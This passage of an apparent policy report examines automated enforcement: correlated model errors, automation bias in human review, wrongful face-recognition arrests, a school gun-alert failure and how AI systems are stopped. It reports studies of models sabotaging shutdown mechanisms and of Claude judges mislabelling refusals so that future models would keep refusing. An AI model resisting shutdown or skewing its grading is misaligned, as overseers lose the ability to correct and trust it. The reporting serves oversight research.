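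The stronger reason to worry is that thousands of agents may be copies of one model. If an update causes that model to flag some harmless kind of document as suspicious, every copy could make the same mistake on the same day. A second model that checks the first may not help if both come from the same developer.

Lynch and colleagues found evidence of such a shared weakness. They asked models to judge 18 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the judges learned that this label would help train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other companies. When the researchers reversed the consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. A stricter definition of the label also greatly reduced the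 errors. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so other companies' models may share different weaknesses. The experiment still suggests that using five checkers from one family can add little protection over using one.

### Whether anyone could step in

The CrowdStrike outage supports the claim that harm can happen faster than people can stop it. People found and withdrew the file in little more than an hour, but repairing the machines took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that stopping the source of a failure may prevent new damage without undoing earlier damage. Stopping an AI agent would present the same problem if other organisations had already acted on its messages.

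Enforcement usually leaves more time to intervene than a software crash does. A four-hour account freeze does little harm to most people, and a wrongful freeze becomes serious over days or weeks. In Thailand, officials announced new rules on the Monday after a weekend of complaints. But Robodebt lasted four years, despite complaints and warnings for much of that time, so people may not intervene even when they have time to.

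A large failure can also overwhelm the people who would correct it. Suppose a bank freezes N accounts by mistake and can review r of them a day. The last customer waits N/r days and the average customer waits half as long, so together they lose about N²/(2r) days of access. At 2,000 reviews a day, a mistake affecting 10,000 people takes five days to clear, and they lose 25,000 days of access in total. A mistake affecting a million people takes 500 days to clear, and they lose 250 million. The second mistake affects 100 times as many people but causes 10,000 times as much lost access.

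This calculation assumes that staff must review each account separately. If the bank knows that one faulty rule caused the freezes and has recorded which accounts that rule froze, it can release them all together. A shared cause can therefore make a failure larger but also easier to repair. Without those records, the bank can't easily tell the innocent customers from the actual money mules whose accounts it froze in the same week.

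### Workarounds and lost fallbacks

People find workarounds while a bank finishes its reviews. Some Thai merchants went back to cash, and families lend each other money. These workarounds are the main reason to doubt that daily life would quickly collapse if payment systems failed.

Workarounds are most useful when few people need them. If a freeze hits 1% of households at random, almost every victim has a neighbour with a working account. Even if it hits half of households at random, someone with five neighbours who might lend her money has only a 3% chance of finding all five of their accounts frozen. But if everyone in the village uses the same bank and that bank fails, none of the neighbours can help. Workarounds can also look suspicious, as a new email address did to the Houston father's mortgage broker.

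The evidence that fallbacks have weakened is mostly anecdotal. Market vendors in Surin kept taking bank transfers because most of their customers no longer carried cash, and American Patriot officers lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can keep the legal authority to switch a system off but be unable to do so because it has no other way to do the work. This outcome is plausible but not inevitable. A government could find out how dependent it has become by asking a benefits office or a hospital to work without its main computer system for a day.

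### Police numbers, robots and drones

Unlike account freezes, physical enforcement is limited by the number of people available to carry it out. If a city had 50 officers free to respond and each armed stop occupied four of them for an hour, they could make only about 300 stops a day, doing nothing else. Flock cameras in Oakland sent about 1,700 alerts a day about stolen vehicles or plates, and police left some alerts switched off to cope. A hundredfold rise in false alerts would therefore not bring a hundredfold rise in armed stops. Officers would soon stop trusting the alerts, though they might first miss emergencies while chasing innocent drivers.

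The number of available police officers does not limit financial and access restrictions. Some physical effects are not limited by it either, because a lender can already disable thousands of cars remotely.

Robots and drones would raise the limit but not remove it. They cost money, need maintenance and charging, and can use only the powers that the law gives their owners. A drone could do little cheaply beyond following and filming a car. Safely holding a struggling person is much harder for a machine than watching or shooting, so machines might, alarmingly, be able to use weapons before they can make a careful arrest.

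Enforcement robots would also remove the check that comes from each officer's own judgment. The officers who stopped Joel Feder in Plymouth heard him out and released him, and officers who receive the same false alert can react differently. A robot might also hear someone out if its designers provided for it, but a fleet would probably run one company's software, so a single bad update could affect every robot. The most important decision is whether to let such machines use force without a person's approval. As long as somebody has to approve each use, staff numbers still limit how many people a fault can hurt.

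### Disruption and catastrophe

A failure could freeze millions of accounts and still be recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "existential" for three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A long disruption doesn't prove that the damage is permanent, because a society that hasn't recovered after five years may still recover after ten.

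They express the difference with a simple identity. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, E one of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the probability of avoiding all three if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophic enforcement failure has a 10% chance and that society would avoid a permanent loss in 999 out of 1,000 such cases. The chance of a permanent loss from such a failure is then 0.01%. Someone could therefore take the risk of a terrible failure very seriously and still think it very unlikely to end civilisation.

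Q is probably high for enforcement failures, because a mass freeze leaves people, factories, farms and most knowledge intact, and a government can order banks to reopen accounts. People could still die because they couldn't buy medicine or because police shot the wrong driver. A failure during a war or an epidemic would be worse, since it could weaken the response to that emergency. But extinction or permanent collapse would require some further cause, which the five premises don't include.

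The second term covers a slower route, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions until people cannot realistically take them back. Enforcement chains could contribute to this if courts, journalists and opposition parties came to depend on the accounts and identities that the chains control. Robodebt ended because lawyers, judges and investigators outside the scheme could still challenge it. An accident is unlikely to permanently stop all such people from mounting a challenge. A government that wanted to silence them would be more likely to succeed. Officials in Henan have already shown how easily they could use a public health system to keep protesters at home.

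## Whether a human reviewer prevents the harm

Organisations that automate enforcement usually promise that a person will look at an alert before anyone acts on it. One of the Spanish banks that blocked Atilio Andrade's accounts said a person always had the final say, and officers in Plymouth looked at the alert about Joel Feder's plate before four police cars boxed him in. This review prevents harm only if the person catches the machine's errors, and researchers can test whether people do.

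To prevent the harm, a human reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the system she is checking, enough time to examine it, the competence to judge it, and the authority to stop the action. She must also risk no more by disagreeing with the system than by agreeing with it. Bank investigators who fear blame for clearing a launderer aren't free to disagree in this way, however well trained they are.

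Reviewers also make mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 alerts are false, a reviewer who catches 40 of the false ones but wrongly dismisses 5% of the 900 true ones leaves 105 mistakes instead of 100, making the system slightly less accurate. But if acting on a false alert does three times as much harm as acting on a true one does good, the harm prevented by her 40 catches outweighs the good lost through her 45 wrong dismissals by 120 to 45. Studies that measure only accuracy can therefore underestimate the value of a reviewer whose job is to prevent wrongful arrests.

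### Experiments on automation bias

The classic research was about aircraft cockpits. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false automated warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

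In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick then had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although accurate gauges were in front of them. Someone who reviews alerts mostly faces the second kind of error, a wrong recommendation.

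Experienced reviewers are better at catching wrong automated suggestions, but they still miss many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

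In a 2025 randomised trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group's accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received only correct advice. Some of that gap reflects the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice, so the trial doesn't isolate automation bias. It does show that the training had not taught the doctors to catch the errors reliably.

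Evidence from a court is more favourable to human judgement. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a Wisconsin county, where researchers randomly chose which of about 1,900 arrest cases would come to the judge with a computer's risk score and recommendation. Providing them did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail. But following the computer alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, with or without its advice.

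### Green's review of 41 policies

Governments have mostly written human review into law without checking whether it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

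The first kind is easy to evade, because an agency can add a clerk who approves everything. It also does nothing about systems in which a person already makes the final decision, including many of the most controversial ones. As for discretion, Green cites evidence that people are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. Police in London judged live face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode computer recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher in doing so when the defendant was Black.

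The documents that ask for meaningful review never define it, but they suggest that reviewers should understand how the system works, consider all the relevant information and be free to disagree with the system. Studies have found that explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

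Green concludes that these policies legitimise tools without reliably reducing their harm. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then respond to criticism of the algorithm's errors by saying that the same staff will correct them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing but approved Loomis's sentence partly because the score had not changed it. Judges have no reason to see risk scores if the scores are not allowed to change any sentence.

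The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the second. Green shows that officials used human oversight to defend their tools, but not that they would have abandoned the tools without that defence. His review also includes a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Still, his remedy follows from either half. He proposes that an agency publish evidence that its staff can do this review, and adopt the algorithm only after public approval.

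### Reviewers who lose practice

AI agents make the reviewer's job harder because they take many steps, faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent keeps asking for permission, its user stops reading the requests after enough harmless ones. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. People who stop doing the work also lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes, as Patriot crews lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

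As a machine gets better, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare moment when it fails, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that when reviewers get worse, the agent could too, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. If users approve bad actions without reading them, their approvals could train the next version to take such actions.

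This is a position paper with no new experiments, and much of the recent research behind it is about programmers and students. The best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors there worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics introduced it. The study was not randomised, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. Nobody has published a similar measurement for bank investigators or police officers, but a police force that relies on face recognition has good reason to test its officers' skills without it.

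### What each person checked in the Lipps case

Police rules commonly require officers to treat a face recognition match as only a lead and to confirm it by other means. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs taken largely from the internet, describes its product the same way. "It generates leads, it does not make identifications," its spokeswoman said in A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026). If such rules work, an officer's investigation should keep most false matches from leading to an arrest.

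In April and May 2025, somebody used false identities to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview, which matched it to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. They gave the result to Fargo's police but never sought charges because they lacked evidence against anybody, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). West Fargo's police therefore had the same lead as Fargo's and didn't arrest her, though they didn't say in their statement whether anyone there doubted the match.

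Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance photographs. This mattered because a fake card can carry anyone's picture, so even a perfect match would have identified only the person pictured, who might not be the person holding the card. The detectives also assumed that the card was the one used in their own case of 9 May, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*.

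A detective compared Lipps with the suspect and reportedly wrote that she appeared to match in facial features, body type and hairstyle (PPC Land, *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*). Lipps's lawsuit alleges that the two women had different faces, builds and tattoos (Gulf News, *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*). The Fargo police did not contact her before the arrest or send the surveillance photographs to the state's intelligence centre, which has staff trained in face recognition. The police chief, Dave Zibolski, said the investigators had also taken steps that did not involve AI, but he did not specify them.

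The case then went to the county prosecutors, and on 1 July a judge signed a warrant that allowed police anywhere in the country to arrest Lipps. Lipps claims that the detective misrepresented the match to them, but the city denies this, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. US marshals, whose task was to find the woman named in the warrant, arrested her on 14 July while she was babysitting.

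Lipps spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail, perhaps partly because of an unrelated probation matter. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* (Sottile, CNN) reports that her lawyers have seen an email that told North Dakota officers about the arrest on the day it happened. She reached the jail in Fargo on 30 October. Police there say they did not know she had arrived until 5 December, because the county had no easy way to notify them. According to the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), they learned on 12 December that her defence lawyer had evidence of her innocence, and first interviewed her a week later. The charges ended on 23 December and she left jail the next day.

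Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and somebody could have looked for them before asking for a warrant. The detective, the prosecutors and the judge all had a chance to stop the case, but no published account shows that any of them checked where she had been.

In mid-March 2026 Zibolski was still defending the process, citing its "checks and balances". A week later he apologised for mistakes, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He told KFGO (2026) that he had found no malicious or intentional conduct and suspected a lack of knowledge or an oversight. The city has since conceded in court that its police had no written policy or in-house training on face recognition. It maintains that nobody broke the law. Prosecutors could still refile the charges.

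### Three cases in Jacksonville

In Florida, the police did make a further check, but it was a poor one. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to a lawsuit quoted by CBS News, an officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen with his phone, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with those pictures. The software returned Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, as a 93% match. A restaurant employee then picked him out of a photo lineup.

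WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports strong reasons for doubt. An employee had said the suspect was a regular customer. A search of plate-reader records had found no sign of Dillon's car in the area. Dillon had told an officer by phone that he was the wrong man and described a scar from his hairline to his nose. When he called the police back to cooperate, the person who answered thought Dillon was the victim of a hoax. Officers arrested him months later, in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges that October.

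The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group representing Dillon, alleges in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* that police left the regular customer and the plate search out of the warrant application. If so, even a careful judge could not have weighed them. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) adds that the officer who swore the affidavit became a corporal that December. The promotion could have many causes, but it suggests that accepting a false match did little harm to his career.

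Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over the April 2025 sale of a stolen car in Jacksonville. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his* reports that officers called him an 85% match. The buyer picked him out of a lineup, but his time cards showed he was at work almost 400 miles away. His lawyer tried for months to present this evidence, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, while Richardson lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

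The sheriff's office said that face recognition was "certainly not the only tool" in the case. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) identifies only one other, the lineup. Sheriff T.K. Waters had said in 2025, about Dillon's case, that he would probably throw out an officer who offered him a match alone as grounds for an arrest. Both statements fit the facts, because there was a lineup as well as a match, but the lineup may add only slightly to the evidence.

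In a third case, Jacksonville police arrested a man identified as Nick in an online child-sex sting. The episode cost him $45,000, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). Prosecutors keep a Brady List of officers whose testimony they consider unreliable. The lead deputy is not on it because it is generally for officers who have been dishonest or arrested, not for those who make mistakes, according to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026). That rule is sensible for a list about honesty, but it means the list gives officers no reason to check a match more carefully.

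### Why a lineup adds so little

Face recognition software searches for similar faces, so an innocent person it returns will usually look like the culprit. A witness who then sees that person beside people who look less like the culprit will tend to pick the innocent person. An officer who compares that person's photograph with the culprit's faces the same problem, so both checks tend to miss the software's mistake.

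If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. The chance that a lead is right therefore cannot exceed the chance that the culprit is in the database, however high the similarity score. Suppose that chance is 60% and the software always finds a culprit who is there. If witnesses pick the real culprit from a lineup 70% of the time and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, a witness's pick raises the probability that the lead is right from 60% to only about 68%. Suppose the police instead look for evidence that the person was in town, and find it for 90% of culprits and 2% of innocent people who live far away. Finding it raises the probability from 60% to over 98%, and not finding it lowers it to about 13%.

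A "93% match" measures how similar two pictures look to the software, not the chance that someone is guilty. Lungu and Johnson, of the University of Virginia, observe that "AI systems produce probabilities, and people treat them as certainties". The mistake is worse with face recognition, because the number may not be the probability of what the reviewer needs to know.

Doubt about a lead can also disappear as people pass it on, as it did with Feder's plate. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to an email list, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that the person in their cases had been "recognized" as Williams,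 who was a suspect in the first county's case.

Her story comes from Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, which lists 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States since 2019, at least seven of which involved a tainted lineup. By June 2026 the ACLU had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests. The list can show how review fails, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out false matches that officers quietly discarded and wrongful arrests in which nobody disclosed the software's role. Yu and Wessler work for the ACLU, which wants to ban police use of the technology, though the facts of the best-known cases do not depend on their account.

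After settling a lawsuit over one of these arrests, Detroit stopped letting officers request a warrant based only on a match and a lineup, and Indiana has a similar law. These rules prohibit the kind of warrant request that led to Dillon's and Richardson's arrests. Fargo now requires a commander to approve each search in advance, limits searches to state and federal centres, and sends all identifications to another commander monthly. The centres' better-trained staff may produce fewer false matches, but approving a search beforehand does not test its result, and a monthly review could come weeks after an arrest.

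### Two European attempts to make review real

European Union law sets more detailed requirements for reviewers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passenger records to national units, whose computers compare them with police databases and preset criteria for suspicious travel. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, but interpreted it strictly. A person must individually review each automated hit before the unit passes it to the police. The unit must give its reviewers clear, objective criteria and keep records so that others can check their work. If a reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the police should give preference to the reviewer's conclusion. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human involvement.

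The court cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when reviewers found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated checks were false matches. This is encouraging evidence for human review, because reviewers removed most of the errors from a very inaccurate list before the police acted. But the figures do not include how many false matches the reviewers missed or how many real ones they discarded. Reviewers may find it easier to stay sceptical of a system that is usually wrong. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a system that is right 99 times in 100 would be harder to supervise.

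The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends human oversight to many other systems. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard a result, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they contain much less about her caseload or what happens to her career if she often disagrees with the system.

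For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 forbids anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement to verify separately matters because, as with checks on plate alerts, a second person who simply trusts the first adds little. Several people approved the case against Lipps, but each relied on the previous person's work.

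The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because a false match in these fields can lead to detention. Waiting for a second reviewer could cause harm during an abduction, but it seems unlikely to have done so in the search for a bank thief whose last known crime was weeks old.

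None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Designs that help reviewers

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these failures involved bad review, and that nobody would abandon auditing because some auditors sign whatever they receive. Roseville's dispatchers, for example, stopped every known plate misread. There is also evidence that some reviewers are better than others. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (David White and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which people reviewed lists of candidates from a passport database. Students made mistakes more than half the time,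 and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Practice alone had not helped the officers, so a force should test its reviewers instead of relying on their years of service.

One useful change is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs on 199 people and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which may be why few companies build them. In Fargo, a detective could have described the woman in the surveillance footage, including any tattoos, before opening the file on Lipps. He could then have checked the match against a description it had not influenced.

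Managers can also mix test cases with known errors into reviewers' work. People tend to miss what they rarely see. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search images for a hidden object, they missed it 7% of the time when it was in half the images, but 30% of the time when it was in one in 100. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how well they work. A bank could do the same with invented fraud alerts. If its staff caught 30 of 50 invented alerts, their true catch rate would probably be between about 45% and 75%. Most institutions that promise human review publish no such estimate. The test alerts would have to stay inside the review system, so that a missed one could not freeze a real account.

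Caseload limits are the simplest protection and probably the most expensive. If a proper check takes five minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day checking, Oakland would need 24 reviewers on duty each day for its 1,700 daily alerts about stolen vehicles or plates. With ten, each alert would get about two minutes. An agency that can't afford the staff could raise the threshold for an alert or review only those that would lead to force, but it should not claim that reviewers have properly checked every alert. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them regular practice at the underlying work.

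Green accepts that such measures may improve review, but doubts that they can fully fix it. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff at some task, then ask the same staff to notice its mistakes. This objection is strongest when reviewers have only the evidence that the algorithm had, so review is most promising when they can consult a source it didn't have. Lipps's lawyer did not need to be better than Clearview at comparing faces, because the lawyer was using bank records.

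Even a correct review helps only if it reaches the people who are about to act. In October 2025 an AI security camera at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a bag of crisps in 17-year-old Taki Allen's pocket as a gun. According to the principal's letter to parents, the school district's safety staff checked the alert and cancelled it. The principal had not seen the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. Officers drew their weapons, forced Allen to his knees and handcuffed him while they searched him, according to Lungu and Johnson.

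## Halting a chain and undoing what it has done

Staff who reviewed the alert about Taki Allen correctly judged it false within two minutes, but police handcuffed him anyway. "Stopping" can mean several things besides cancelling an alert. Prevention keeps an action from starting, as when a bank gives its software no permission to freeze an account that receives wages. Pausing a system stops new actions but leaves earlier ones in force. If a bank switches off a faulty fraud filter at noon, the accounts it froze at eleven stay frozen. A recall withdraws a signal from everyone who received it. Repair addresses harm already done, such as a bounced rent payment.

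Fully reversing an automated decision requires recalling what was sent to others and repairing the harm it caused. An organisation that can pause its own system often can't do either. The police in Plymouth could silence the alert about Joel Feder's licence plate on their own screens, but they couldn't recall it from the next town.

### The timing condition

A pause or recall prevents harm only if it gets there first. After an error, somebody has to notice it, decide to act and get a message to whoever is about to cause the harm. The message then needs time to take effect. The condition is

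detection + decision + transmission + effect < time until the harm.

People easily forget that a halt or correction doesn't work instantly. A train needs distance to brake, and an officer who hears a correction over the radio needs a moment to lower his gun.

An institution can meet the condition by speeding up any of the steps on the left or by delaying the harm. California delays the harm by requiring a dealer to warn a buyer at least 48 hours before disabling a car. Speeding up a step can save no more time than that step was taking. If a correction takes three days to reach other banks, cutting the decision from an hour to a second barely shortens the total time.

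### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses Omnilert, a program that searches school camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Allen was eating crisps with friends after football practice when Omnilert flagged an image of him. He was 16, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, though some accounts say 17. The company's staff looked at the image, thought it showed a gun and forwarded it to the school system within seconds.

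The alert went out at 7:04, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). By 7:06 three people had reviewed and cancelled it: the school system's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers, and a school-safety facilitator with the county police. The Banner, citing an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, reported that fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. So about 17 minutes before the first officer reached the school, at least one person working with the police knew there was no gun.

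The principal, Kate Smith, had received the alert as a text message. These texts were meant only to inform principals, since the safety staff decided whether to call the police. She opened the video and zoomed in on the picture. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the text cancelling the alert. Smith said she had also tried to contact the safety staff. At 7:17 she reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. She noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

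The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The report did not mention the software or the cancellation. The officers who searched Allen found only the crisp packet. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, says police held other students at gunpoint too.

The stop failed because the cancellation did not reach the officers in time. Detection and decision together took at most two minutes, and the harm began at least 19 minutes after the alert. Allowing one minute for officers to change their approach after hearing a correction, the cancellation had at least 16 minutes to reach them, which was ample time for a phone call. Faster reviewers would have made no difference, because the cancellation sat unread on the principal's phone while the original alert was passed on by a different route.

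It was also unclear who was supposed to call the police. The school system's spokeswoman first said that Smith had followed protocol, but three days after the incident she said administrators were expected to deal directly with the central safety staff.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director told The Banner. This arrangement seems better, because fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County needed a police response, and principals there mostly received warnings that the safety staff would soon dismiss. But principals who don't see the alerts can't catch a real gun that the reviewers miss. Sending them the alerts after the review would keep some of that protection, with a delay of about two minutes.

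The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, moving everyone from text messages to the Omnilert app, and training staff twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators. Training is probably the weakest of these measures, because a principal who believes she is looking at a gun may forget her training. A safer measure would be for the app to replace the picture in a cancelled alert with the word "cancelled".

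Even that would not reach the police. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the Inspector General found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved. A dispatcher who could look up the alert would have had six minutes, from 7:17 to 7:23, to see that it was no longer valid.

### What a stop needs besides a button

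In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that a stop button works only as part of an institution. He asks what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Baltimore County had good answers for the alert itself. The software allowed a cancellation, the safety staff had the authority to make one, and reviewing the images gave them enough evidence. But the principal's belief that there was a gun also counted, and was enough to send police to the school.

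Perez distinguishes four types of stop, which become harder in different ways.

| Type of stop | Perez's example | What makes it difficult | A parallel in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Somebody has to press the button | An officer who can see that a plate alert is a misread |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | A sudden halt can itself cause an accident | A bank releasing thousands of accounts, some of which belong to thieves |
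| Networked | Railway | The message must reach people elsewhere, and one halt affects others | The cancelled alert at Kenwood |
| Distributed | AI agents | Nobody controls the whole system, and it may act around the stop | An agent that has already emailed the police |

Even a simple stop button can fail if nobody presses it. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

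People who send a stop signal need to know that it has arrived. On current trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver but doesn't apply the brakes, since passengers are usually safer at the next platform. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so, and after seeing no response about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

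AI agents may also resist being halted. In one set of experiments that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Another agent was too obedient, shutting itself down, deleting its files and handing over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. Perez accepts that many of the experiments are contrived and can't show how common resistance is. He also points out that a model can act only through ordinary software, so its operator can cut it off by revoking its passwords. But this does not retrieve messages the agent has already sent.

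### Counting stops in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify each case independently, and applied rules he had set in advance when their classifications differed. He then excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm.

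Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 cases, or 80%. In the other 241, companies or other private organisations stopped it themselves in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, and courts ordered one in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases, and an automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32.

Perez also classified 340 of the 972 cases as ones where somebody could have used an existing stop. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, and he judged that the gap was legal or institutional in 506 of them and technical in 126. For physical harms, however, about 80% of the gaps were technical.

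The 80% figure is not the failure rate of attempts to stop AI. The database includes harms and near misses, but only those that somebody reported, and people are less likely to report a harm that a cutoff quietly prevented. This probably makes automatic cutoffs look rarer than they are. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete. When a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case counts as "no stop".

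Using language models as coders adds further uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%, but Perez's adjusted measure of agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% and 41%. Two models from rival companies can also make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 cases on which they agreed and changed the coding of five, though he had chosen harder cases, so the true error rate may be lower.

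Some categories are also debatable. Robodebt is listed among the court-ordered stops because a court set aside one woman's debt, although the government had already stopped raising debts by that method. Perez counts harms from deepfakes on platforms as legal gaps, but acknowledges that anyone who gave more weight to the difficulty of screening deepfakes would call many of these gaps technical. His claim that the missing element is mostly legal depends heavily on how he classifies these harms.

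His survey covers forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

### The stop function in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

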